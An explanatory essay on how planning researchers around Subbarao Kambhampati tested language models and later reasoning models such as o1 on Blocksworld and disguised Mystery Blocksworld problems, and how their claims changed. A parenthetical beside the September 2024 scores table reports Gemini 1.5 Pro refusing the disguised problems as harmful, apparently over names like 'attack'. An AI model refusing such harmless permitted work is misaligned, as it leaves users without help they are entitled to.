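# How Planning Skeptics Reformulated Their Claims for Large Reasoning Models

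## Planning problems, reasoning models and the critics

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence. Its programs take a formal description of a situation and a goal and work out a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. In 2022 a group of planning researchers led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University began to test whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could do the same, and concluded that they could not. They argued that a language model rebuilds a likely answer word by word from patterns in its training text, which they call approximate retrieval, instead of searching for a solution. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long stretch of text before it answers, and it solved many of the problems the group had used as evidence. The critics responded with new claims about what such models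 do. Whether those claims give up the old argument, add to it or merely restate it depends on some details of planning and of how developers train the models.

### A planning problem with three blocks

A classical planning problem consists of a start state, a set of actions and a goal. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), the group's test suite for language models, gives the standard definition. A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can be taken, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. If every precondition holds in state *s*, taking the action leads to a new state, which is *s* minus the facts the action deletes, plus the facts it adds. Each action has exactly one outcome. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a state in which every goal fact holds.

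Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998 for the International Planning Competition, a contest among planning programs. A PDDL domain file describes the actions that all problems of one kind share, and a second file lists the objects, starting state and goal of a single problem.

The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a single hand rearranges blocks on a tabletop, one at a time. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. Blocksworld has four actions, and the last column of the table gives their names in a disguised version of the domain.

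| Action | Must hold first | Becomes true | Becomes false | Disguised name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | Attack x |
| Put down x | hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | hand holds x | Succumb x |
| Stack x on y | hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x, y is clear | Overcome x from y |
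| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | Feast x from y |

Take three blocks: red, blue and orange. At the start the blue block sits on the orange one, the orange and red blocks stand on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have orange on blue. (This is an example from PlanBench without its fourth block, which never moves.) One plan is:

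1. Unstack blue from orange.
2. Put down blue.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on blue.

The start state permits only two actions, unstacking blue and picking up red. Orange cannot move first because blue is on top of it. Unstacking blue fills the hand, so the hand must place blue somewhere before it can move orange. Because steps interfere with each other in this way, planning takes more than listing sensible actions. The problem also gets harder quickly as blocks are added. Three blocks allow 22 states, counting those in which the hand holds a block; five allow 866, and ten allow about 105 million.

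The critics also disguise the same problem by changing its vocabulary, a technique they call obfuscation. In the version called Mystery Blocksworld, object b craves object c, province holds of objects a and b, planet holds of objects a and c, and there is harmony. The goal is that object c craves object b. The plan is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, and overcome c from b. "Craves" stands for "is on", "province" for "is clear", "planet" for "is on the table" and "harmony" for "the hand is empty", while a, b and c are the red, blue and orange blocks. Every precondition and effect is unchanged. A harsher variant replaces the names with random strings, so that "is clear" becomes tv30k33pzoulq16w.

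### Planners, verifiers and two kinds of guarantee

A classical planner is a program that reads the PDDL files and searches possible sequences of actions until it reaches the goal. Fast Downward and LAMA are two that recur in this debate. Such a program treats "on" and "craves" as equally arbitrary labels, so obfuscation makes no difference. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, ran Fast Downward on 600 Blocksworld problems of three to five blocks and on the disguised versions. The planner solved all of them, taking about a quarter of a second each on average.

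Checking a plan takes much less work than finding one. A verifier, such as the program VAL that the critics use, starts from the initial state and goes through the proposed actions in order, testing each action's preconditions and updating the facts, then compares the result with the goal. If the plan is to pick up orange and stack it on blue, VAL rejects it at the first action because orange is not clear. Another plan is to unstack blue, stack it on red, pick up orange and stack that on blue. This differs from the plan above, but it works, so a verifier accepts it, whereas a comparison with a stored answer would not. A verifier that tests only validity will also accept a wasteful plan. On one four-block problem in PlanBench, OpenAI's GPT-4 used six actions where four would have been enough, and the evaluation counted the answer as a success.

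Soundness and completeness separate planners from systems that merely tend to be right. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) defines a system as sound if every plan it outputs is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. For the three blocks, a sound planner will never output the plan that begins by picking up orange, and a complete one will eventually output a plan that works. If the goal were to have orange on blue and blue on orange at once, no plan would exist, and a sound planner would output none.

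Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone. A program that never outputs anything is sound, and so is one that guesses at random and outputs only what a correct verifier accepts, though it may never find a plan. Completeness means that the search will in principle find a plan if one exists, but not within any set time. When Corrêa and colleagues gave LAMA half an hour and 8 GiB of memory for each of 45 Blocksworld problems, with up to 477 blocks, it solved 28. A language model is neither sound nor complete, but it may still be right nearly all the time, and a good part of the later dispute is about how much that should count.

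### How developers train the two kinds of model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters, which are billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions being followed well and on people's preferences between answers. The critics call the result a vanilla language model. Its training text may include many plans, but none of this training requires a program that checks whether a plan works.

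A large reasoning model, or LRM, starts from a model of this sort and goes through another round of training, on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI kept the details of o1 to itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own recipe a few months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which has served as the reference ever since. In its simplest form, which produced a model named R1-Zero, it goes like this:

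1. The developers pick a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a programming task with test cases.
2. The model writes 16 attempts. Each consists of intermediate tokens, the working text that others call a chain of thought, followed by a final answer.
3. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward. A smaller rule rewards the model for marking off the intermediate tokens from the answer.
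4. The training procedure adjusts the parameters so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The adjustment in the last step depends on how an attempt compares with the others in its group. If *r* is an attempt's reward, its "advantage" is *r* minus the mean reward of the 16 attempts, divided by their standard deviation. Suppose, ignoring formatting, that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A rare success therefore has a larger effect than a common one. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the adjustment, so the starting model must already solve a problem occasionally to learn from it.

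DeepSeek repeated the cycle for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its intermediate text grew much longer. DeepSeek had not specified what that text should say. It based the reward on the final answer and the format, so a muddled passage that happened to precede a correct answer also became more likely. For R1, the version meant for the public, DeepSeek added examples of readable working and a reward for keeping to one language. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) describe the training in much the same terms in *Position*, and stress that it does not guarantee that the intermediate tokens are correct.

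The method needs only a supply of problems and a verifier for each. *ReSyn* (2026) applies it to synthetic tasks paired with their own checking programs, and a Blocksworld problem paired with VAL would also qualify. It is still the main approach, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes it as central to most recent progress on reasoning benchmarks. R1 used the verifier only during training, and the finished model answers without one.

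### The critics and their quarrel with recall

Kambhampati had worked on planners for decades before taking up this subject. ASU News' *ASU engineering professor elected as ACM Fellow* (2019) reports that Kambhampati joined Arizona State in 1991 and was elected a fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery for contributions to automated planning and human-aware AI. Arizona State University's profile page, *Subbarao Kambhampati*, also lists a term as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Karthik Valmeekam and Kaya Stechly, both members of Kambhampati's laboratory, are joint first authors of the group's first study of o1. Sarath Sreedharan, who moved from Arizona State to Colorado State University, worked on the earlier tests.

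The group began with GPT-3 in the summer of 2022. Kambhampati (2024) recalls in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that most claims that language models could reason were still anecdotal then. Planning allowed more systematic tests because the field already had problem generators, planners to supply reference solutions, verifiers to check the answers, and a clear definition of success. A Blocksworld plan either works or fails when executed, whereas a chatbot's wedding plan usually looks fine because nobody executes it line by line and readers forgive the gaps.

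The deeper worry was how a model arrives at a correct answer. Kambhampati draws a comparison with the old job-interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think. Now a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied collections of interview questions, and a model trained on a large part of the web has been exposed to more of them than anyone. A right answer alone doesn't show whether the model used recall or reasoning, but changing the problem in a way that matters only to recall should help distinguish them. A system that finds plans from the stated preconditions and effects should solve the disguised three-block problem as readily as the plain one, while a system that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should do much worse. The test is sensible but not conclusive, because a person who solves the plain version at once might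 well struggle with one worded in terms of provinces and cravings, and we would not conclude that she had memorised the first answer.

The critics always allowed that language models could be useful for planning. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) examined whether a model's guesses could help a planner or a verifier even if the model could not plan by itself, and reported that this use was more promising than autonomous planning. The group later used the name LLM-Modulo for this arrangement, in which the model proposes plans and a sound verifier accepts or rejects them.

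Other researchers shared the negative half of this view. According to the 2023 study, parallel work by other groups largely agreed with it. Corrêa and colleagues, planning researchers who now argue that newer models have overturned the verdict, list several papers that supported it. In 2023, Bo Liu, Peter Stone and colleagues proposed having the language model translate a problem into PDDL and leaving the planning to a classical planner. Harsha Kokel, Michael Katz and colleagues, and separately Sukai Huang, Trevor Cohn and Nir Lipovetzky, reached similarly sceptical conclusions in work that circulated in late 2024 and appeared at conferences in 2025.

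The Arizona group's own claims, in order of date, run as follows:

- May 2023: language models by themselves rarely produce plans that work, but their guesses can help a planner or verifier that does the checking (*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*).
- 2023 to March 2024: what passes for reasoning in these models is approximate retrieval. Kambhampati made the case first on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery and then in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*
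- September 2024: o1 is a fundamentally different kind of system, a large reasoning model, and seems to be an approximate reasoner. It still offers no guarantee that its plans are correct (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*).
- April 2025: training of the DeepSeek kind compiles the verifier's signal into the model, for longer and longer problems. Kambhampati and colleagues set this out in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*
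- May 2025: intermediate tokens can improve a model's answers without meaning anything (*Beyond Semantics* (2025)).
- 2026: describing those tokens as thoughts gives users false confidence and sends researchers down fruitless paths, so the field should stop doing it (*Position*).

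## The original claim that language models retrieve approximately

The argument starts from a contrast between a language model and a database. A database returns its records exactly, whereas a model that rebuilds text word by word cannot guarantee an exact copy even of something it met in training. Kambhampati traces the models' strengths and weaknesses to this one process: mixing fragments sometimes yields something new and useful, and sometimes something false. The essay, like the 2023 column for Communications of the ACM from which it grew, concludes that what models do is "a form of universal approximate retrieval", which people can mistake for reasoning. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

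1. Training a model to predict the next token gives little reason to expect it to plan, because planning usually requires search.
2. A system that works out plans from the stated preconditions and effects is indifferent to the names of actions and objects.
3. The success rate of language models collapses when the names change.
4. Their successes on the original problems therefore come from retrieval.

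The opening premise rests partly on an argument about time. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) imagine asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. If the theorem follows, a search will eventually confirm it, but if it doesn't, the search may run forever. The model produces its "yes" or "no" as quickly as any other word, so it cannot have carried out the search. In a footnote, they consider the reply that a model could write out its steps first, but set it aside because this changes the prompt or the training. Reasoning models do write out their steps first, and write more steps for some problems than for others, so the argument does not apply to them as it stands.

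In an April 2024 talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) used random 3-SAT to illustrate how a system could get right answers without a procedure for finding them. Random 3-SAT is a family of logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists clauses of three terms, and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. A random puzzle almost always has a solution when there are few clauses per variable and almost never does when there are many, with a sharp switch between the two. A learner trained on an enormous number of puzzles could pick up on the ratio of clauses to variables and use it to classify new puzzles well as solvable or unsolvable, without solving any.

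If the renaming results hold, they show that a language model does not plan the way Fast Downward does. Concluding that it retrieves instead also requires assuming that following the stated rules and recalling text are the only two possible explanations, and the point about training makes that assumption seem reasonable. The conclusion is therefore an inference to the best explanation, and the group presents it that way in its experimental papers. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GPT-4's occasional successes were "likely connected to pattern matching", though the group was less cautious in its essays and talks.

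### What renaming did to the scores

Valmeekam and colleagues describe eight kinds of test in PlanBench, including checking a plan, replanning after an unexpected change and recognising the same goal in different words. Most of the argument has been about just one, in which the model must produce a plan for each of the 600 Blocksworld problems that Fast Downward solved. The plans need between 2 and 16 actions. The prompt explains the actions and their restrictions, usually in English, and then states the problem, sometimes after one solved example. A program extracts the plan from the reply and VAL checks it.

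GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 problems with one example. GPT-4 solved 206 in 2023, which Kambhampati's essay rounds to 30%. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same problems in PDDL, it solved only 75. They also gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 produced a valid plan.

When the problems were disguised, the number GPT-4 solved fell from 206 to 26 with an example in the prompt, and from 210 to 1 without one. When the names were random strings, it solved 12 with an example and none without. It did somewhat better on the disguised problems when the example showed how to keep track of the facts after every action, solving 54, or 9%.

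The group kept testing new models on the same problems until September 2024. The table gives each model's better result from the two standard prompts, as Valmeekam and colleagues reported that month.

| Model | Blocksworld, solved of 600 | Mystery Blocksworld, solved of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 5 |
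| GPT-4o | 213 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 26 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 205 | 15 |

The best vanilla model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, reached 62.6% on the plain problems. No model reached 5% on the disguised ones, and the best score there still belonged to GPT-4, by then one of the weaker models on the plain version. That is roughly what one would expect if progress had come from greater familiarity with text about stacking things. (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score for the disguised problems. It refused to answer them on the ground that doing so would be harmful, presumably because of action names like "attack".)

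A further test made the retrieval explanation more plausible. Language models translate well between equivalent descriptions, and GPT-4 could solve about 35% of the plain problems. The group therefore put the dictionary in the prompt, so that GPT-4 could translate the disguised problem back into blocks, solve it, and translate the answer. If GPT-4 had combined these two abilities, it should have scored about 35% again, but it scored 10%.

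Valmeekam and colleagues rechecked GPT-4's plain Blocksworld plans under rules that ignored preconditions and never deleted facts. About 39% of the plans still failed to reach the goal, so errors about how actions interfere with one another do not explain all the failures.

The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret. The group fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, and it then solved 122 of the 600. They described the effect as limited, and 20% is a poor score for a planner, but the same model family had solved 1% without the extra training. *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, reported that training on optimal plans did help. Kambhampati allowed that more data and effort might raise the scores, but said this would only convert planning into retrieval.

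### Worked examples and larger problems

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user includes worked examples with the intermediate steps written out, hoping the model will follow the same procedure on a new problem. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested how far models generalize from such examples, using a very easy kind of Blocksworld problem in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. A tower of *n* blocks takes 2(*n* − 1) actions.

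GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems with no examples and 59.3% with worked examples of exactly this kind of problem. The examples showed towers of two or three blocks, while the test problems had up to twenty, and accuracy fell steeply as the towers grew, whichever prompt was used. Fast Downward solved every problem. Because the procedure is the same for three blocks as for twenty, the critics concluded that GPT-4 had matched its answer to the examples and had not learned the procedure.

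They also concluded that only the narrowest prompt helped much, but their own table only partly supports this. One prompt taught a general method for solving any Blocksworld problem by taking everything apart and then building what the goal requires. GPT-4 solved 51.3% of the towers with it, not far below its score with the narrow prompt, and Claude 3 Opus did better with the general method than with the narrow one (37.1% against 24.5%). Their finding that the gains did not extend to larger problems is better supported.

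Even that claim has exceptions. GPT-4 Turbo, shown worked examples, was asked whether a coin was still heads up after a series of steps in which someone either flipped it or left it alone. Its accuracy stayed above 90% until the sequences reached 31 steps. Kambhampati reported in the April talk that a model solved 12 out of 12 problems with up to 15 blocks when the tower had to be in alphabetical order, and 59 out of 60 when it had to dismantle a tower. The critics say these tasks only require continuing an obvious pattern. That may well be right, but it makes the claim harder to test, because any procedure that does carry over can be redescribed as a pattern.

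Two smaller findings from the same study matter for later work. The first concerns arithmetic expressions such as 3/(9−(5+1)). All five models tested correctly answered all 118 additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions of two single digits that give a single-digit result. Yet GPT-4 Turbo still got about half of the longer expressions built from these operations wrong, even with worked examples. Stechly and colleagues inferred that accumulated slips in single operations did not explain the failures. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model may do a sum correctly on its own and still copy the wrong number when the sum is part of a long expression. The second finding is that worked examples containing mistakes helped almost as much as correct ones. Accuracy on coin flips was 96.8% with faulty examples and 98.9% with correct ones, and on a task of joining the last letters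 of words it was 48.2% and 51.1%, respectively. So the group already doubted that written steps help because of their content.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

Many researchers hoped that a model could improve its answers by criticising them. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a model that solves problems only moderately well might still check answers well. The critics replied that this reasoning applies to a system that searches for answers but not to one that retrieves them, because a retrieving system produces a verdict the same way it produces an answer.

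Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this with GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. Besides the two versions of Blocksworld, they used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and graph colouring, in which no two connected points may share a colour. Each task had 100 problems. GPT-4 proposed an answer, judged it in a separate query, and tried again with its own criticism in the prompt until it approved an answer or ran out of rounds. For comparison, the researchers had a sound verifier judge the answers instead. In the simplest version, the verifier gave no feedback, and the researchers repeated the original question until an answer passed.

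| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 judges its own answers | Sound verifier points out the first error | Sound verifier, up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

Self-criticism worsened GPT-4's results on three tasks because the model rejected correct answers. In a separate check of 500 disguised plans, it rejected 100 of the 103 valid ones. It gave 398 correct verdicts (79.6%), only one more than it would have by rejecting every plan.

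On plain Blocksworld, though, self-criticism raised the score from 40% to 55%. Stechly and colleagues acknowledge the gain and note that a sound verifier raised the score far more. Kambhampati, summarising two earlier studies in his essay, writes simply that performance worsens, which doesn't fit the Blocksworld result. Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that detailed feedback hardly matters doesn't fit Blocksworld very well either, since pointing out the first error gave 87% and merely saying "wrong" gave 60%. The strongest result, in the table's last column, is that a weak guesser with a sound verifier does much better than the same guesser alone, even when the verifier explains nothing.

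### The LLM-Modulo proposal

The group therefore proposed LLM-Modulo, whose full design uses a set of critics instead of a single verifier. Hard critics test correctness, for instance by running VAL or checking a budget. Soft critics assess style and preferences, and can be language models. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model generates another plan. The system outputs a plan only when it passes every hard critic.

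According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the combined system is sound because its hard critics are sound, but whether it is complete depends on whether the model ever proposes a plan that works. Valmeekam and colleagues had tested a simple version in 2023 on 50 problems per domain that GPT-4 had already failed, with up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL. GPT-4 then solved 41 in Blocksworld, 35 in a package-delivery domain called Logistics, and 5 in Mystery Blocksworld. Because the test included only problems GPT-4 had failed, these results are not comparable with the scores on the full set.

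They also passed GPT-4's faulty plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a draft and repairs it. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 15.8 search steps when it started from an empty plan and 8.9 when it started from GPT-4's draft. GPT-4's drafts didn't help on the disguised problems, which replaced the familiar names (16.1 steps).

Kambhampati and colleagues concede that where a planner can handle a problem, it may cost orders of magnitude less to run than a language model. They argue for using language models on problems that nobody has written out fully in PDDL, such as planning a trip with a budget and a few vague preferences. On a travel benchmark where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.7%, they report roughly a sixfold improvement within ten rounds.

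The proposal included using the plans that left the loop as training data to improve the model's guesses, since all of those plans would be correct. This idea became important later. The proposal also allowed for learned verifiers. Arora and Kambhampati (2023), in *Learning and Leveraging Verifiers to Improve Planning Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models*, trained the small model GPT-2 to generate Blocksworld plans and then trained a copy of it to verify whether each action was allowed. With 25 attempts per problem, adding the verifier raised the success rate from 37.5% to 65.5%, and the share of problems in which the system proposed a plan with an illegal action fell from 52.5% to 5%. The verifier could still be wrong, so the system could not guarantee correct plans.

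### Objections to the inference

Kambhampati used a small experiment to answer the objection that people, too, struggle with meaningless names. Five people each attempted one Mystery Blocksworld problem for $10, with another $15 if the plan worked. All five succeeded. He said in the talk that people can reason step by step but often prefer not to, and that money helps. The experiment shows that the disguise doesn't make the task impossible for humans, but not how much harder it makes it. The participants could also take their time working out the plan, whereas the models in the standard test mostly had to answer straight away.

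A more serious difficulty is that a failure alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism behind it. The Alignment Forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* describes a recurrent argument in which the critic grants that models do impressive things, shows that they fail on a simple toy problem, and infers that the impressive things are not what they seem. That inference requires an account of why the model failed. Suppose a model works out each action from the stated rules, but gets 5% of actions wrong when the names are familiar and 25% wrong when they are not. It would complete a twelve-action plan correctly 54% of the time in the plain version and 3% of the time in the disguised one. Those figures are close to the real scores of the best vanilla models, yet this hypothetical model uses the same procedure in both versions.

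Under this explanation, a model that got a quarter of its actions wrong should still solve more than half of the disguised problems that need only two actions, but Valmeekam and colleagues report that vanilla models struggled on even the smallest problems. The failed translation test also counts against it. The retrieval account therefore explained the 2024 data better than this simple rival did, but the data did not rule out every mixture of rule-following and recall.

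A deeper problem is that nobody defined "retrieval" precisely enough to measure it. It can't mean looking up a stored answer, because five blocks can stand in 501 arrangements, which gives about 250,000 pairs of start and goal. The critics also chose Blocksworld partly because new problems are easy to generate. Kambhampati says explicitly that the models mix and match, but the essay gives no threshold for how much mixing would count as computation. It also classifies in advance any improvement from fine-tuning as retrieval, so a low score supports the claim and a high score after training doesn't count against it.

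In the self-verification paper, Stechly and colleagues fairly accuse the optimists of "shifting definitions". They complain that optimists attribute a model's successes to generalisation but blame its failures on a lack of training for the task or a poor prompt. The group therefore stuck to problems with a formal standard of correctness, which shows whether an answer is right but not how the model arrived at it.

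Later work has tended to replace the broad question of whether language models retrieve with narrower ones. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses renaming to test whether a model can build a representation of a domain from the PDDL alone, without relying on what the words mean. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) argues that planning by language models involves two distinct abilities. Researchers can judge whether a model passes tests of this sort without agreeing on a definition of retrieval.

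### Five commitments and their scope

The original position contains five claims that later evidence can support or weaken. The table lists each claim with the systems on which the critics tested it and the exceptions they allowed before o1.

| Commitment | Tested on | Exceptions allowed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Obfuscated problems stay out of reach | Vanilla models from GPT-3 to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o | None stated |
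| (b) Written-out steps do not carry over to larger problems | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, with hand-written examples | Tasks that only require continuing a pattern |
| (c) Models cannot reliably check their own answers | Mainly GPT-4 | Questions of style; models trained on examples of errors and corrections |
| (d) Reliable plans need an outside verifier | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with verifiers added | Learned verifiers, for anyone willing to do without soundness |
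| (e) The mechanism is approximate retrieval | Inferred from the other results and from how models are trained | None; fine-tuned models included |

Nearly all the evidence came from vanilla models, since there was little else to test, but the papers and talks before o1 used the broader terms "LLMs" and "auto-regressive LLMs". The restriction to "vanilla" models came with the evaluation of o1. The narrower reading of (a), that language models will remain unable to solve disguised problems, is defensible because the argument always concerned systems that retrieve. If a new system solves such problems, the critics can say that it isn't a system of that kind, but then they must give up either the prediction for language models in general or the claim that o1 is a language model.

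The critics' claim (b), about written-out steps, already covered more than vanilla models. By early 2024 some researchers were training models on the full record of a solver's search as well as on its solution, which was among the closest published work to a reasoning model at the time. In the April talk Kambhampati saw "little reason to believe it generalizes", a prediction about a kind of training that later results can contradict.

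The claim about self-checking, (c), included an exception from the start. Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that there was no prior reason to trust a model's criticism unless it had trained on "corrections data" as well as correct data. A reasoning model whose training rewards it for catching its own mistakes arguably falls under that exception, so success at self-checking would weaken the critics' position less than success on disguised problems would.

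"Reliable" in (d) could mean that every plan is guaranteed to be valid or that plans usually work. Under the first meaning, the claim holds for any system that can make mistakes, however rarely, and no test score can refute it. Under the second, a sufficiently accurate model refutes it. The difference hardly mattered in 2024 because GPT-4 met neither standard. Soon after o1 appeared, the group applied the design to reasoning models by pairing o1 with an outside verifier in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024).

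The mechanism, (e), is the hardest to check, and the critics were least willing to allow exceptions to it. Kambhampati had described fine-tuning as compiling slow reasoning into fast recall well before anyone outside OpenAI could examine a reasoning model. The same idea reappeared in 2025 as an account of reinforcement learning, and its value there depends on whether it predicts anything.

### Telling a concession from a change of words

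Philosophers of science commonly think about how theories change under pressure in terms set out by Imre Lakatos. He argued around 1970 that scientists rarely abandon a theory at the first contrary result, and are often right not to. Instead, they protect a central idea by adjusting the assumptions around it. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only accommodate known results. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They worked out where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Astronomers also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit. No one ever found it, but the proposal was still respectable because people could test it by looking for the planet.

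A planning critic's reformulation is a concession if it withdraws one of the five commitments, substantive if it makes a new prediction that could fail, and verbal if it does neither. A single paper can concede one point and make a new prediction about another, so each claim has to be classified separately. "Models will eventually fail on harder problems" is too vague to count as a prediction that could fail, unless it comes with some idea of how hard the problems must be.

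Those who accuse the critics of moving the goalposts have a case. The group had presented obfuscation as a way to tell planning from recall, and for two years it cited near-zero scores on disguised problems as evidence of recall. After o1 solved about half of the disguised problems, the group placed it in a new category and asked about its cost and guarantees.

The reply is that scientists ought to revise their claims when new evidence appears. OpenAI had trained o1 differently from its predecessors and described it as a new kind of model. The critics tested it within about a week of its release and published scores that damaged their own earlier case, which people trying to hide a defeat would be unlikely to do. Planning researchers had also cared about cost and guarantees for decades, and LLM-Modulo was built around guarantees, so neither concern was new.

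Both sides can be right about different claims. The complaint is fair when skeptics quietly drop an old claim and put nothing testable in its place. But openly withdrawing a claim, or replacing it with one that could prove false, is a legitimate revision, even if the only reason for it was that a model did better than expected.

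## Reasoning models as a separate class of system

OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Valmeekam and colleagues had results within about a week and published them in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, along with the first reformulation of the skeptics' claims. They described earlier language models as roughly "approximate retrievers", but wrote that o1 seems to have been trained to be "an approximate reasoner", and they placed it in a separate class, the large reasoning model.

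The statement in the title "LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?" is true only if o1 is not an LLM. o1-preview solved 587 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, so anyone who counts it as a language model has to give up the claim that LLMs can't plan, at least for problems of that size. The group kept the claim by narrowing its subject from language models in general to vanilla ones. They also narrowed their general conclusion to "planning cannot be generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone". Few people would dispute that, and it is hard to see what could refute it, since a critic can always say that a model which plans well must be doing something besides retrieving.

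Valmeekam and colleagues presented the distinction as OpenAI's own. The launch post gave this reading some support, since in it OpenAI (2024) described a new level of capability and said it was "resetting the counter back to 1" in naming its models. But the post uses only the term "reasoning" models, never "large reasoning model". The o1 system card, a safety report of the same date, refers to "the o1 large language model family" (OpenAI, 2024), and the accompanying technical post is titled *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI had said that it trained o1 differently and that o1 spent longer on each answer, but the critics added the claim that o1 was no longer a language model.

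### What o1-preview solved

The Blocksworld results below come from the September paper. Valmeekam and colleagues' October preprint, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, added Logistics (the package-delivery domain) and Sokoban. In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares in a cramped warehouse but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

| Problems | o1-preview solved |
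|---|---|
| Blocksworld, three to five blocks | 97.8% |
| The same problems, disguised (Mystery Blocksworld) | 52.8% |
| The same problems, with random strings as names | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 94% |
| Logistics, disguised | 52% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks, plans of 20 to 40 steps | 23.6% |

The results on disguised problems were the strongest evidence against the old position. For two years no vanilla model had reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, but o1-preview solved 52.8%. The Mystery vocabulary had been public since 2022, so it might have been in o1's training data. To rule this out, Valmeekam and colleagues generated new names from random strings, and o1-preview still solved 224 of the 600 problems (37.3%). They also switched the prompt from English to PDDL for this test, so the new names may not explain the whole drop.

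The same results suggest that o1 differed from its predecessors in more than its average score. A worked example in the prompt had helped GPT-4 with the disguised problems, but o1-preview solved more of them without the example (317) than with it (247). A model that depended on imitating the example should not have done better without it.

On plain Blocksworld, o1-mini solved 340 problems, fewer than LLaMA 3.1 405B, Claude 3 Opus or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the disguised version, it solved 115, more than four times as many as the best vanilla model. Its score fell much less than theirs when the words changed. This is probably the best behavioural evidence that reasoning models are a separate class, because a general improvement in ability would have raised the plain score too.

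Of the 110 problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 26, mostly those that needed fewer than 28. A small, constant risk of error at each step cannot explain so steep a fall from its 97.8% success rate on the original set. Even if every plan in that set had only two actions, which would make the implied risk as high as possible, the model would have made an error in about 1.1% of actions. At that rate it would still complete 64% of 40-step plans, so the risk must have risen as the problems grew. A limit on the length of the intermediate text may have contributed. The number of hidden tokens levelled off on longer problems, and the group suspected that OpenAI had capped it in the preview version.

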